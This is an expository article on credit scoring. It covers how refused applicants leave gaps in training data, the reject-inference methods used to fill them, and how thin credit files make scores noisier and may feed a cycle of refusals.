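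Most of these immigrants soon got a score. Among those who arrived at 22, about 30 percent had a score that same year and more than 80 percent had one by age 26. In a March 2025 version of their paper, Cookson and colleagues found that immigrants' scores were 20 to 35 points higher than those of non-immigrants as soon as they entered the credit market. The December 2025 version also reports higher first scores, but gives the average gap at fixed ages. Among people born in the same year who first appeared in the same ZIP code, immigrants scored 27 points higher at age 30 and 33 points higher at age 40. Their scores were higher despite shorter credit histories, which count against a borrower in both FICO and VantageScore.

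Even these scores seem to have been slightly too low. When Cookson and colleagues compared people with the same score at age 30, immigrants were 1.4 percentage points less likely than non-immigrants to have had a delinquency by age 37. The rate for non-immigrants was 27.2 percent. The score therefore overstated immigrants' risk, making it somewhat miscalibrated by the definition given earlier.

Access to credit improved more slowly than scores. Within about five years of arriving, immigrants were as likely as others to have a credit card, but their card limits took up to a decade to catch up. By age 37 they were 13 percentage points less likely ever to have had a car loan and 7 points less likely to have had a mortgage.

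Immigrants differ from other Americans in many ways, so Cookson and colleagues also compared immigrants with each other. They paired people born in the same year who had arrived one year apart. Two years after the later group arrived, its members' credit card limits were $1,825 lower on average. The gap took about nine years to close, after which the later arrivals had slightly higher limits. After thirteen years, they were still 0.9 percentage points less likely to have had a mortgage.

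Cookson and colleagues say that their design is not causal. Someone who arrives a year later has a year less of credit history, but also a year less of American wages, savings and work experience, and any of these differences could delay a mortgage. Lenders may also consider immigration status, which federal law allows, so a low credit limit may not be a response to the blank file. Weak demand for credit is a less convincing explanation for the early delays, because immigrants in their twenties applied for credit more recently, on average, than non-immigrants did. The pattern reversed slightly in their thirties, perhaps because earlier refusals had discouraged them. The gaps persist among people who were still in the data in 2024, so they are not explained by immigrants leaving the country.

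The sample also includes only people who had a Social Security number and at least an application for credit on record by 2011. It excludes undocumented immigrants and anyone who never applied to a lender that reports to the bureaus. This matters for the feedback loop because the high scores describe only immigrants who entered the credit system, and those outside it may have been better or worse risks.

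## Why refused applicants leave a gap in the training data

In 2012 LendingClub, an American online lender, turned down about six applications for every loan it issued. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 337,277 rejections and 53,367 loans with a final outcome, of which 8,644 ended in default. Nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, so anyone who trains a model on these records has to assume something about those applicants, even if only that they resemble the borrowers.

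### What the lender wants to know and what it sees

Let X stand for everything the lender has recorded about an applicant. The lender wants P(repay | X), the probability that an applicant with record X would repay. Its data contain only P(repay | X, approved), the repayment rate among applicants with that record who got a loan. One identity connects the two:

P(repay | X) = P(approved | X) × P(repay | X, approved) + P(refused | X) × P(repay | X, refused).

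The lender can estimate every term on the right except the last.

Suppose 1,000 people with identical thin credit files apply for a loan, and 900 of them would repay it. Loan officers look at bank statements, approve the 100 applicants with the most savings, and never enter the savings in the lender's database. Of those 100, 97 repay. A model trained on these loans will predict that 97 percent of people with such files repay. But only 803 of the 900 refused applicants, or 89.2 percent, would have repaid, so the model overestimates their repayment rate.

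Suppose instead that the lender runs a program for people whom other lenders have turned down. It approves the 100 applicants who qualify and refuses the rest. Credit files do not show other lenders' refusals, so this reason for approval is missing from the data too. If 80 of the 100 repay, the model learns a repayment rate of 80 percent. This time the model is too pessimistic, because 820 of the 900 refused applicants, or 91.1 percent, would have repaid.

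The bias can run in either direction, and which one cannot be determined from the repayment records alone. If a lender approves 100 of 1,000 applicants and 97 of those 100 repay, then without further assumptions the repayment rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 9.7 percent, if every refused applicant would have defaulted, to 99.7 percent, if every one would have repaid.

The observed rate matches the one the lender wants if two conditions hold. Approval must depend only on X and chance, and applicants with every value of X must have had some chance of approval. If the officers had drawn the 100 names by lot, for example, about 90 would have repaid. Statisticians call the first condition "missing at random" and the second "overlap". *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on both conditions to get a single answer from such data. When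 the decision maker saw information missing from the data, the paper can only narrow the answer to a range.

Lenders tend to meet one condition at the expense of the other. If software applies a strict cutoff and the next model keeps all the old model's variables, approval depends only on recorded facts, but nobody below the cutoff can get a loan. If officers can override the software, some people below the cutoff get loans, but often for reasons that aren't recorded.

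A model has to extrapolate when it scores applicants unlike any the lender approved. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) gives the example of a lender that refuses everyone who is unemployed. Its next model cannot use unemployment as a variable, because none of its borrowers were unemployed when they applied. A variable's relationship with default risk can also look linear among approved applicants but curve among the riskier people the lender refused.

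Doctors face a version of this problem when they order a definitive test for only some of their patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this medical version, called "verification bias", to 1983, and credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing selective labels for machine learning in 2017. An untested patient still either has the disease or doesn't. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for missing outcomes like this, which exist but go unobserved, and also for outcomes that exist only if the decision maker says yes. Lending seems closer to the second kind, since repayment depends partly on the size and price of the loan, and a refused applicant has no loan.

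### Ways to fill in the missing outcomes

*Can reject inference ever work?* (Hand and Henley, 1993) reviews methods of reject inference, the practice of estimating these missing outcomes. It concludes that the distribution of the refused applicants cannot help unless the lender adds further assumptions. For instance, a lender may know that 300 of the people it refused had high card balances, but that does not show whether they would have repaid.

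Reweighting, also called augmentation, makes some borrowers count more than others. The analyst estimates each applicant's chance of approval and groups applicants with similar chances. Suppose the lender approved 50 people in one group and refused 150. Each of the 50 then counts four times in training, once for themselves and three times for the people refused. If 40 of the 50 repaid, the analyst is in effect assuming that 120 of the 150 would have too. The method is therefore reliable only if approved and refused applicants in the same group are equally likely to repay. In the savings example, each of the 100 borrowers would count ten times and the estimate would still be 97 percent.

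Other methods assign outcomes to refused applicants by score band. The simplest version assumes that refused applicants default as often as borrowers with the same score. *An Empirical Survey of Reject Inference Techniques* (Gregory and Etimova, 2013) lists this assumption as a disadvantage of one such method. A variant called parceling lets the analyst assume that refused applicants are riskier. If the analyst triples the default rate in the savings example, the estimate for refused applicants becomes 9 percent, fairly close to the true 10.8 percent. In the other example, tripling the rate gives 60 percent, but the true rate is 8.9 percent. Parceling works if the analyst already knows roughly how much riskier the refused applicants are.

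The economist James Heckman's selection model is designed to estimate that difference from the data. It uses one equation for approval and another for repayment, and allows the unexplained parts of the two to be correlated. Suppose a lender assigns applications to its officers at random. A strict officer approves 10 percent of hers, and 97 percent of those borrowers repay. A lenient officer approves 50 percent, and 92 percent repay. This pattern suggests that officers approve the best risks first, and the model extends the trend to people both officers would refuse. For a reliable estimate, the lender needs data on something that affects approval but not repayment, such as which officer handled the application. The standard versions of the model also assume that the unexplained parts follow a normal distribution.

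A related approach needs the reverse, a "shadow variable" that predicts repayment but had no separate influence on approval. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reanalyzed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger data set, and found no usable shadow variable in either. He argues that this was bound to happen because a lender trying to predict repayment will use any characteristic that helps, so any variable that predicts repayment well will already have influenced approval.

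Self-learning is a machine-learning method that first trains a model on the borrowers and applies it to the refused applicants. It then adds the applicants with the most confident predictions to the training data, treating the predictions as real outcomes, and trains again. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, point out that the standard method assumes approved and refused applicants come from the same distribution. They do not, because the lender's own scoring separated them, and each round of training can build on the previous round's mistakes.

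The remaining option is to look up how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, which a credit bureau may have on record. The analyst must then assume that these applicants would have repaid the refused loan as they repaid the other one, and that they resemble applicants whom every lender refused. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia studied this practice in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, using a nationally representative sample of credit bureau records. They found that leaving out refused applicants significantly affected forecast accuracy. But the method provides no repayment data on applicants whom every lender refused. According to *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), buying such data is also unrealistic for some lenders.

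### A lender that approved almost everyone

To test any of these methods, a researcher needs to know whether refused applicants would have repaid their loans. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, used data from a British lender that approved virtually all of its 12,208 applicants for a period in 1997 to learn about them. The lender also recorded which applicants it would normally have refused. A loan counted as bad if the lender sent it to debt recovery within 12 months.

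The lender would normally have approved about two-thirds of these applicants. A model trained only on that two-thirds had an AUC of 0.7818 across all applicants, compared with 0.7837 for a model trained on everyone. Reject inference therefore had almost no room to improve the AUC, and reweighting lowered it to 0.7765. Nearly 30 percent of the normally acceptable applicants turned out to be bad risks, so the data already contained many examples of them.

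Crook and Banasik then simulated stricter lenders. They trained a model on the Scottish applicants, used it to rank the 9,668 English and Welsh ones, and pretended the lender had approved only the top fifth, the top two-fifths and so on.

| Share approved | AUC on approved applicants | AUC on all applicants | AUC on all, after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.865 | 0.782 | 0.737 |
| 40% | 0.825 | 0.793 | 0.710 |
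| 60% | 0.818 | 0.801 | 0.792 |
| 80% | 0.811 | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| 100% | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.805 |

In the second column of AUCs, the strictest lender, which approves one applicant in five, gets 0.782 instead of 0.805. Part of this loss may come from having less data, since the strictest lender's model learned from 1,289 people and the full model from 6,446.

Reweighting made the strict lenders' models worse, and Banasik and Crook's later paper explains why. When only the top fifth got loans, 37 unusual borrowers at the bottom of the ranking had to represent 4,641 applicants. These borrowers were much better risks than the people they stood for. Six of the 37, or 16 percent, went bad, compared with a true share of 39 percent among all applicants outside the top fifth.

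The other methods made little difference. One form of extrapolation labels refused applicants with the accepted-only model and then trains again. Crook and Banasik called it "both useless and harmless". A Heckman-type model, tested in the later paper, raised the AUC for the strictest lender from 0.7842 to 0.7844. The estimated correlation between the unexplained parts of approval and repayment was almost zero, so the model had almost nothing to correct.

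That last result is weak evidence about lenders whose officers rely on savings or other unrecorded facts. In this experiment, a statistical ranking determined the approvals, and the hidden information came mainly from a few variables that the researchers had withheld from the second model. Banasik and Crook expected these corrections to work best where the approval decision contains a lot of information about repayment that the new model lacks. The experiment is also a poor guide to people with nearly empty files, because its applicants had enough data for 46 variables.

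Crook and Banasik found that the strictest lender would have done better if it had known how common bad risks were among all applicants. Its model classified 70.2 percent of all applicants correctly, against 73.7 percent for the model trained on everyone. With a cutoff set to match the overall share of bad risks, the same model would have reached 72.6 percent. Most of the loss came from not knowing how many of the refused applicants were bad risks, and much less from not knowing which ones.

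### Loans made without a score

Reject inference did somewhat better in a more recent test. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. The data included 39,579 approved applications and 18,047 refused ones, with 2,409 facts about each. Monedo had also issued 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. Of these borrowers, 66 percent fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 percent of those Monedo had approved in the usual way.

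The main data set probably leaves out many refused applications. It contains about two approved applications for every refused one, but Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's historical approval rate at 20 to 40 percent. Even if every refused applicant had defaulted, the mix in the data set would produce 58 percent bad loans, not 66.

Their version of self-learning is designed to limit the damage from wrong guesses:

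1. Discard the refused applicants who look least like borrowers, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those who look most like borrowers, because they add little.
2. Take a random sample of the rest and score it with a logistic regression.
3. Label only the highest and lowest scores, and add more bad risks than good ones, since refused applicants probably default more often.
4. Train a more powerful model, made of many decision trees, on the borrowers and the newly labeled applicants together.
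5. Repeat until an estimate of its performance on approved and refused applicants combined stops improving.

The labels come from logistic regression because its probabilities are better calibrated and, unlike decision trees, it can extend a trend beyond the borrowers' range. The table compares the results on the 1,967 unscored loans. Its last column shows the share of loans that would be bad if a lender approved the best-scoring 20 to 40 percent of applicants.

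| Method | AUC | Bad loans among those approved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Call every refused applicant bad | 0.668 | 31.4 |
| Heckman type, bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2 |
| Labels from bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1 |
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9 |
| Heckman type, two-step | 0.803 | 23.8 |
| Score bands (parceling) | 0.804 | 24.0 |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5 |
| The new self-learning method | 0.817 | 22.1 |

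Three of the six older methods in the table had a slightly higher AUC than a model that ignored the refused applicants. Only two of those three, reweighting and the two-step Heckman model, also had fewer bad loans. Two others did much worse on both measures. The new method cut bad loans by 1.8 percentage points. Kozodoi and colleagues report that its lead on both measures is statistically significant, but their 100 trials all reuse the same 1,967 loans, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are. Several of the researchers had also worked for the company.

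In simulations, where the researchers knew every outcome, the method recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the missing outcomes. It helped only when the lender approved fewer than about one in five applicants. The best versions labeled 3 to 9 percent of the refused applicants. Labeling all of them made the training data look like the applicant population but added many wrong guesses and produced worse models. The Heckman model outperformed this method once people used a fact hidden from the model to override more than a fifth of the automatic decisions.

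*Combating Sampling Bias* describes a related self-training method that a lender adopted. Early results suggested that it could raise approvals by up to 8.8 percent with a similar default rate. This evidence is useful because the additional borrowers go on to repay or default, but it covers only the refused applicants whom the new model judged safe.

### A model tested only on approved loans

Lenders usually test a model on loans held back from training. If those are all approved loans, the test has the same gap as the training data. Crook and Banasik called the resulting error "accept analysis delusion". In their strictest case, a lender would have measured an AUC of 0.865 when the figure for all applicants was 0.782. It would also have counted 89.3 percent of its classifications as correct, against 70.2 percent among all applicants. Predicting repayment for everyone in the approved test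 group would have been almost as accurate, because 89.1 percent of them repaid.

The AUC on approved loans was too high in both the British and the Spanish data, but it could be too low in other cases. If a lender refuses all the obviously bad risks, the people who remain may be harder to rank.

Testing only on approved loans also makes it harder to choose between models. Kozodoi and colleagues (2019) trained many versions of a scoring model and ranked them by AUC, once on approved loans and once on a sample that represented all applicants. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, so a lender that picked the best performer on approved loans would have done about as well by picking at random. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) warns that the problem especially affects comparisons between groups.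 If a lender approves 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, its test covers most of the first group but only a small, highly selected part of the second.

Kozodoi and colleagues (2024) propose a repair they call Bayesian evaluation. It starts with the probability of default that an existing score gives each refused applicant, and uses it to draw a random outcome. If the probability is 60 percent, it draws "default" with probability 0.6 and "repay" with probability 0.4. The method then combines the simulated outcomes for all refused applicants with the real ones from borrowers, and calculates the AUC or any other measure. It repeats this process many times and averages the results.

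On Monedo's data, Bayesian evaluation reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 with approved loans alone to 0.011, and the error in the estimated share of bad loans from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. The method is circular, because the score that supplies the probabilities was itself built from approved loans. In the simulations, even badly distorted probabilities gave better estimates than leaving out the refused applicants. A test on approved loans put the share of bad loans at 1.4 percent when it was really 21 percent. Bayesian evaluation cut the typical error from 20 percentage points to 9, which was still far from exact.

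Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that lenders have more to gain from testing their scoring models better than from training them better. For a $375 loan on which a default costs half of what the borrower owes, they estimate that self-learning adds $2.97 in profit, while using Bayesian evaluation to choose the approval rate adds $29.27. The second figure is doubtful because it is 7.8 percent of the loan, and the same paper gives the largest gain from Bayesian evaluation as 5.67 percentage points per dollar lent. Either figure is well above the gain from self-learning, but both are based on assumed loan sizes and interest rates, not on Monedo's accounts.

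Newer studies also find that the usual tests can lead to the wrong choice. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* presents another self-labeling method and reports a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and a reject-inference measure of how the method changes the set of people a model would accept. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) compared accuracy with the quality of a model's rejections on three real data sets. The quality of rejections improved when a lender approved a few applicants the model would have refused, to learn their outcomes. Accuracy was highest when the lender approved none of them, so a lender relying on accuracy would have decided against collecting the missing data.

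## Why thin files make scores less accurate

Most people who fail to get a mortgage already have a credit card or a car loan, so a credit bureau has records of how they repay other debts. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) used those records to test VantageScore 3.0 on all mortgage applicants, including those lenders refused. The score was less accurate for minority and low-income applicants. Changing the model hardly narrowed the gap in accuracy, but differences in what the credit files contained accounted for about half of it.

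### Testing a score on refused applicants

Blattner and Nelson started with TransUnion's files on 50 million people, covering 2009 to 2017. They added demographic details from a marketing company, mortgage records from property deeds and public data on 6,954 lenders. TransUnion matched the marketing data to the credit files and removed people's identities before returning the combined data. Blattner and Nelson inferred race from names and addresses, and classed applicants as low-income if TransUnion's estimate of their income was in the bottom quarter.

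They treated a mortgage lender's hard inquiry as an application, and assumed it was refused if no new mortgage appeared in the next three quarters. By this rule, about 20.3 million applications succeeded and 27.4 million were refused, though some of those counted as refused probably came from buyers who changed their minds.

Blattner and Nelson applied the usual definition of default, 90 days behind within 24 months, to applicants' credit cards, car loans and home-equity lines. This is an imperfect substitute for mortgage default. Among approved applicants, 42 percent of those who defaulted on another debt also fell behind on the mortgage, and only 35 percent of those who fell behind on the mortgage had defaulted on another debt. The measure also leaves out the 9 percent of refused applicants who had no open account in those two years, some of whom probably had the thinnest files.

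The score's AUC was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others (0.805 versus 0.863), and 9 percent lower for low-income applicants than for those with higher incomes (0.787 versus 0.868). Whether scores are also too high or too low on average for some racial groups is a separate dispute.

Testing only approved borrowers could have hidden much of the racial gap in score accuracy. In a sample of approved mortgages, where borrowers had reported their own race, the AUC gap was 0.025 instead of 0.058.

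### Is the model or the data at fault?

Blattner and Nelson divide a score's error into three parts. Let θ be an applicant's true probability of default, X the credit file as it is now, and X* an ideal file with every useful fact in it. Let f be one model for everyone, f_g a model built for the applicant's own group, and f*_g a group model built on the ideal files. Then

f(X) − θ = [f(X) − f_g(X)] + [f_g(X) − f*_g(X*)] + [f*_g(X*) − θ].

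A score's error has three parts. Approximation error arises when a single model misses patterns that differ between groups. Data error arises when the file is sparse or leaves out something useful. Irreducible error is the uncertainty that would remain even with perfect records. For example, a person with a spotless file may lose their job next year, which nobody could learn from the file. In an earlier version of the paper, Blattner and Nelson used only two categories, "modeling bias" and "data bias". A developer can fix modeling bias by training the model differently, but fixing data bias requires different data.

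To test for approximation error, they trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants. Some models used up to 219 facts from each credit file. They then tried two remedies. First, they trained a separate model for each group, so that the minority model would not learn patterns that hold only for the majority. Separately, they gave both groups equal weight in training, so that the larger group would not dominate. The table shows AUCs for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, with VantageScore for comparison.

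| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Gap by race | Gap by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 | 0.086 |
| One XGBoost model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| Separate XGBoost models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| Groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

Neither remedy made much difference. Blattner and Nelson conclude that a given pattern in a credit file means much the same thing for both groups. The models trained separately for each group relied on similar variables in similar ways. Separate training also barely improved a simple logistic regression, which is worse than a flexible model at predicting group membership, so a flexible model's ability to infer the group probably doesn't explain why separate training helped so little.

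### What the files contain

The score's accuracy varied much more with what was in the file. Its AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Accuracy also fell when a file contained an old default. In Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), Laura Blattner explains that a single default from several years ago may reveal little about the future. A thin file contains few other facts to weigh against it.

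To measure how much these differences mattered, Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' files into nine groups by thickness, mortgage history and past defaults. They called a file thin if it had ever held fewer than nine accounts or covered less than ten years, so many thin files still contained a good deal of information. Four of the nine groups show the main pattern.

| Kind of file | AUC, non-minority | AUC, minority | Share of non-minority applicants (%) | Share of minority applicants (%) |
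|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, no default | 0.827 | 0.752 | 15.1 | 14.3 |
| Thin, serious default | 0.688 | 0.665 | 10.9 | 23.8 |
| Thick with a mortgage, no default | 0.820 | 0.792 | 25.3 | 11.1 |
| Thick with a mortgage, serious default | 0.756 | 0.738 | 9.8 | 12.4 |

They then calculated how large the gap would be if the score worked equally well for both groups within each kind of file, so that only the mix of files differed. The difference in mix accounted for 0.025 of the 0.054 gap by race in this sample, or 46 percent, and for 53 percent of the gap by income. These figures are approximate because a population's AUC is not simply the average of the AUCs of its parts.

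Thin files explain only part of this half. Thin files without a default were about equally common in both groups, and for non-minority applicants the score ranked them as well as it ranked thick ones. The groups differed far more in how common thin files with a serious default were. This distinction matters for the feedback loop because a refusal can keep a file thin, but a default appears on it only after someone has lent the person money. People with thin and thick files may also differ in other ways. Someone with two accounts may be younger or have a less steady income than someone with twelve, so opening ten more accounts would not necessarily make the first person's score as accurate as the second's.

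The other half of the gap remained among applicants with the same kind of file, mostly those with no default on file. The score was worse at predicting a minority or low-income applicant's first default. Blattner and Nelson suspected that these applicants might borrow more from payday lenders, who usually do not report to the main bureaus. Adding payday loan records from a specialist bureau did not shrink the gap. Their remaining explanation is irreducible error, meaning error that more data would not remove, since earlier research had found that minority and low-income workers' earnings are more exposed to recessions. They also found that people in these groups moved more often from a clean file into default, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. They could not rule out that other data, such as bank-account records, would help.

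### Better models on the same files

Blattner and Nelson write that more advanced prediction technology cannot fix the problem. Their results support this for the gap in accuracy between groups, but not for accuracy itself. XGBoost's AUC for minority applicants was 0.840, higher than VantageScore's 0.829 for everyone else.

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, dispute the finding about the accuracy gap. They used Experian files on a million households to train a model that combines a neural network with decision trees, and compared it with a widely used conventional credit score. The new model raised the AUC from 0.802 to 0.881 for people in mostly Black and Hispanic ZIP codes and from 0.864 to 0.910 for everyone else, so the gap shrank by about half, from 0.062 to 0.029. The gap between the poorest fifth and the rest shrank from 0.132 to 0.053. They then calculated how accurate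 each score would be if low-income people had the same mix of thin and thick files as others. The conventional score's AUC for low-income people rose by 0.040, while the new model's fell slightly. They conclude that thin files are more of a problem for conventional scores than for a good model.

The two studies may disagree partly because they tested different people. Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants and inferred each person's race, whereas Albanesi and Vamossy studied a sample of everyone with a file and, in their main sample, inferred minority status from the neighborhood. A commercial developer might also be unable to match the new model because, as Albanesi and Vamossy acknowledge, score makers may impose constraints on their models, such as a rule that an extra missed payment can never raise a score. Running both methods on the same applicants would help settle the question.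 Neither study can show how accurate a model would be for people with no accounts to fall behind on.

A more accurate model can also leave some groups worse off. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used traditional and machine-learning models to predict defaults on American mortgages. According to Albanesi and Vamossy's summary, the machine-learning model was more accurate for every group, but Black and White Hispanic borrowers became worse off relative to White and Asian borrowers.

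In an invented example, an old model gives 1,000 applicants the same 10 percent risk of default. A more flexible model uses a pattern in their files to put 500 at 5 percent and 500 at 15 percent. Group A has 300 people in the safer half and 200 in the riskier half, and group B has the reverse. Average predicted risk falls to 9 percent in A and rises to 11 percent in B, although the new predictions are more accurate for both. If lenders charge riskier borrowers more, B now pays more on average. But a lender that refuses anyone above 8 percent would have rejected all 1,000 applicants under the old model, and under the new one it accepts 300 from A and 200 from B.

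Fuster and his coauthors report a similar split in a column for VoxEU. Machine learning had unequal effects on the interest rates of borrowers who got mortgages, but it benefited disadvantaged groups in approval decisions. In the published paper, they distinguish two ways a better model can affect groups differently. It may find real relationships that a simpler model misses, as in the example, or it may infer a characteristic it is not allowed to use, such as race, from other facts. They changed the model and kept the data the same, whereas Blattner and Nelson asked how lending would change if the data became more informative.

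### How noise turns into refusals

Blattner and Nelson treat a credit score as an applicant's true quality as a borrower plus random noise. A lender that knows a score is noisy should not take it at face value. It should move its estimate towards the average for applicants of that kind, and move it further when the score is noisier. With a single score s, the best estimate is

estimate = μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (s − μ),

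where μ is the group's average quality, τ is the spread (standard deviation) of quality within the group, and σ is the spread of the noise. The fraction in brackets is the weight the lender gives the score.

Suppose quality has a mean of 50 and a spread of 10, and two applicants both score 70. For the first, the noise is 5, so the weight is 100/125, or 0.80, and the estimate is 50 + 0.80 × 20 = 66. For the second, the noise is 11, the weight is 100/221, or 0.45, and the estimate is 59. A lender with a cutoff of 60 approves the first applicant and refuses the second. An applicant with the noisier score would need about 72 to get the loan, instead of 62.5.

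| | Noise of 5 | Noise of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for a score of 70 | 66 | 59 |
| Estimate for a score of 30 | 34 | 41 |
| Share approved with a cutoff of 60 (%) | 13 | 7 |
| Share approved with a cutoff of 40 (%) | 87 | 93 |

When the cutoff is below the average, noise has the opposite effect. With a cutoff of 40, the lender refuses an applicant with a score of 30 if the noise is 5 but approves the same applicant if the noise is 11, because it relies less on a noisier score and assumes the applicant is closer to average. Noise therefore hurts a group when lenders approve few of its applicants and helps it when they approve most of them. Blattner and Nelson found that lenders approved 37 percent of minority applicants and 55 percent of others. In their model, an approval rate below half means that the average applicant is below the cutoff, so noise should reduce approvals for the minority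 group.

The full model gives the lender a second signal, which stands for everything other than the score, such as the applicant's debts and the value of the house. The estimate becomes

estimate = (h₀μ + h₁s₁ + h₂s₂) / (h₀ + h₁ + h₂),

where s₁ is the score, s₂ is the other information, and each h is a precision, meaning 1 divided by the variance. The lender gives more weight to whichever signal is more precise.

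This lender knows the average quality of each group and how noisy that group's scores are. Real lenders may not use race in this way, but they can see that a file is thin. A scoring model also makes some of the adjustment itself, because a nearly empty file contains little information that would move its score far from the average for such files.

### Estimating the noise

To estimate how much lenders know, Blattner and Nelson needed the default rate of borrowers who had barely qualified for approval. These borrowers should be clearly riskier than a lender's average borrower if the lender's information is good, but equally risky if it is worthless.

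They found such borrowers through bank examinations. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 requires regulators to check whether banks serve their entire local communities, including poorer areas. Examinations come at fixed intervals, and banks tend to lend more freely in the months before one. If an approaching examination leads a bank to make ten extra loans and three extra borrowers default, the default rate among these extra loans is 30 percent. Because the schedule does not depend on local conditions, the extra loans probably reflect looser standards rather than a change in who applied.

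Among minority borrowers who refinanced a mortgage, 6.9 percent of marginal borrowers defaulted, compared with 5.5 percent on average. For non-minority borrowers, the rates were 6.3 and 4.2 percent. The marginal rates are imprecise. The standard error for minority borrowers is 2.6 points, larger than the 1.4-point gap between their marginal and average rates. The estimate for low-income borrowers, 13.8 percent, is even less reliable.

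The examinations help show how much lenders know in total. To separate the score from lenders' other information, Blattner and Nelson looked at how closely scores and defaults moved together, since noise weakens that relationship. They estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants' scores as for other applicants' scores. The invented figures of 5 and 11 have the same ratio but exaggerate the effect, because the estimated noise is small compared with the real differences between applicants. If the score were the lender's only signal, its weight would be about 0.87 for minority applicants and 0.98 for others.

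### Simulating equally precise scores

Blattner and Nelson then simulated a mortgage market in which minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's. The minority approval rate rose from 37.4 to 45.4 percent, which narrowed the gap with other applicants from 17.1 to 9.1 percentage points. Lenders also made fewer mistakes. The share of refused minority applicants who deserved approval fell from 9.7 to 6.0 percent, and the share of approved minority applicants who deserved refusal fell from 14.1 to 5.1 percent.

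The paper's abstract reports that equally precise scores could cut disparities for disadvantaged groups by about half, but for approvals this holds only for minority applicants. Equally precise scores reduced the approval gap between low-income and higher-income applicants only from 17.8 to 17.0 percentage points. The share of refused low-income applicants who deserved approval rose from 6.2 to 8.6 percent.

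The simulation holds fixed each group's true default risk and the quality of the lender's other information. Loans therefore do not change anyone's ability to repay, and lenders do not adjust interest rates. The cutoff can change, however. More accurate scores let fewer bad risks through, and the model assumes that competing lenders pass on the savings by accepting more people until they only break even. Putting the paper's estimates into the formula with an unchanged cutoff raises minority approvals by less than one point, so nearly all of the 8-point gain appears to depend on lenders relaxing their standards. The gain could be much smaller if lenders kept the savings as profit.

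In another simulation, where lenders had to decide by credit score alone, the share of refused minority applicants who deserved approval rose from 9.7 to 14.0 percent. For low-income applicants, it doubled to 12.6 percent. What lenders learn outside the credit file therefore seems to protect some people whose scores are misleading.

### Credit score hysteresis

Economists use the word hysteresis for a condition that outlasts its original cause. In 1986, Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers applied it to European unemployment, which stayed high for years. Blattner and Nelson suggest that lending has a similar problem, which they call "credit score hysteresis". Unequal access to credit leaves some groups with less informative files, which makes their scores noisier. Lenders then refuse more people in these groups, which leaves their next files less informative too.

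Blattner and Nelson directly measured the lower accuracy of scores for people with sparse or troubled files. They then estimated how noisier scores lead to more refusals, using a simulation that depends on the assumptions above. The last step in the feedback loop, in which a refusal leads to a thinner file and a less accurate score years later, is an inference. Blattner and Nelson had files covering up to nine years but did not report how refused applicants' files developed compared with those of similar people who got the loan, so they describe their findings as pointing to the "potential" for hysteresis.

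Even if the loop works as described, it may not explain the whole gap in accuracy. About half of the gap remained between people with similar files, and some of the rest came from past defaults. To measure how much a refusal itself contributes, researchers need to compare nearly identical applicants, some of whom got a loan and some of whom were refused.

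## How a lending decision changes later repayment and later records

People with a default in their credit file usually borrow less afterwards, but the file may not be the reason. Someone who lost a job and missed payments might have borrowed less even if nobody had recorded the missed payments. To isolate the effect of the record, researchers look for events that change the file but not the person's circumstances, such as a legal deadline for deleting old information.

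### When a bankruptcy disappears from the file

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires bureaus to delete a bankruptcy after ten years. Most people's finances don't change suddenly on that date, so a jump in their scores probably comes from the deletion. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, used Experian's files on 44,353 people with a bankruptcy on record in July 1994, and compared changes in their scores in the tenth year with changes in other years. Before the deletion, the best-scoring filers ranked between the 40th and 50th percentiles of people without a bankruptcy. Afterwards they rose by 19 percentile points on average. The better-scoring filers also gained about $1,800 in credit card limits. The deletion made no clear difference for the lowest-scoring filers, perhaps because their files contained many other negative entries.

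The higher scores lasted less than a year. By September 1997, filers whose bankruptcies had left their credit records at least 17 months earlier scored 8 points lower than their old scores predicted. They were also more likely to be behind on a payment, and they owed $8,208 more than predicted. Musto concludes that lenders who could no longer see the bankruptcies lent these people too much. But his predictions came partly from people with no bankruptcy on file, who may have differed from the filers in ways the scores didn't capture, so the filers might have fallen behind even without the extra lending.

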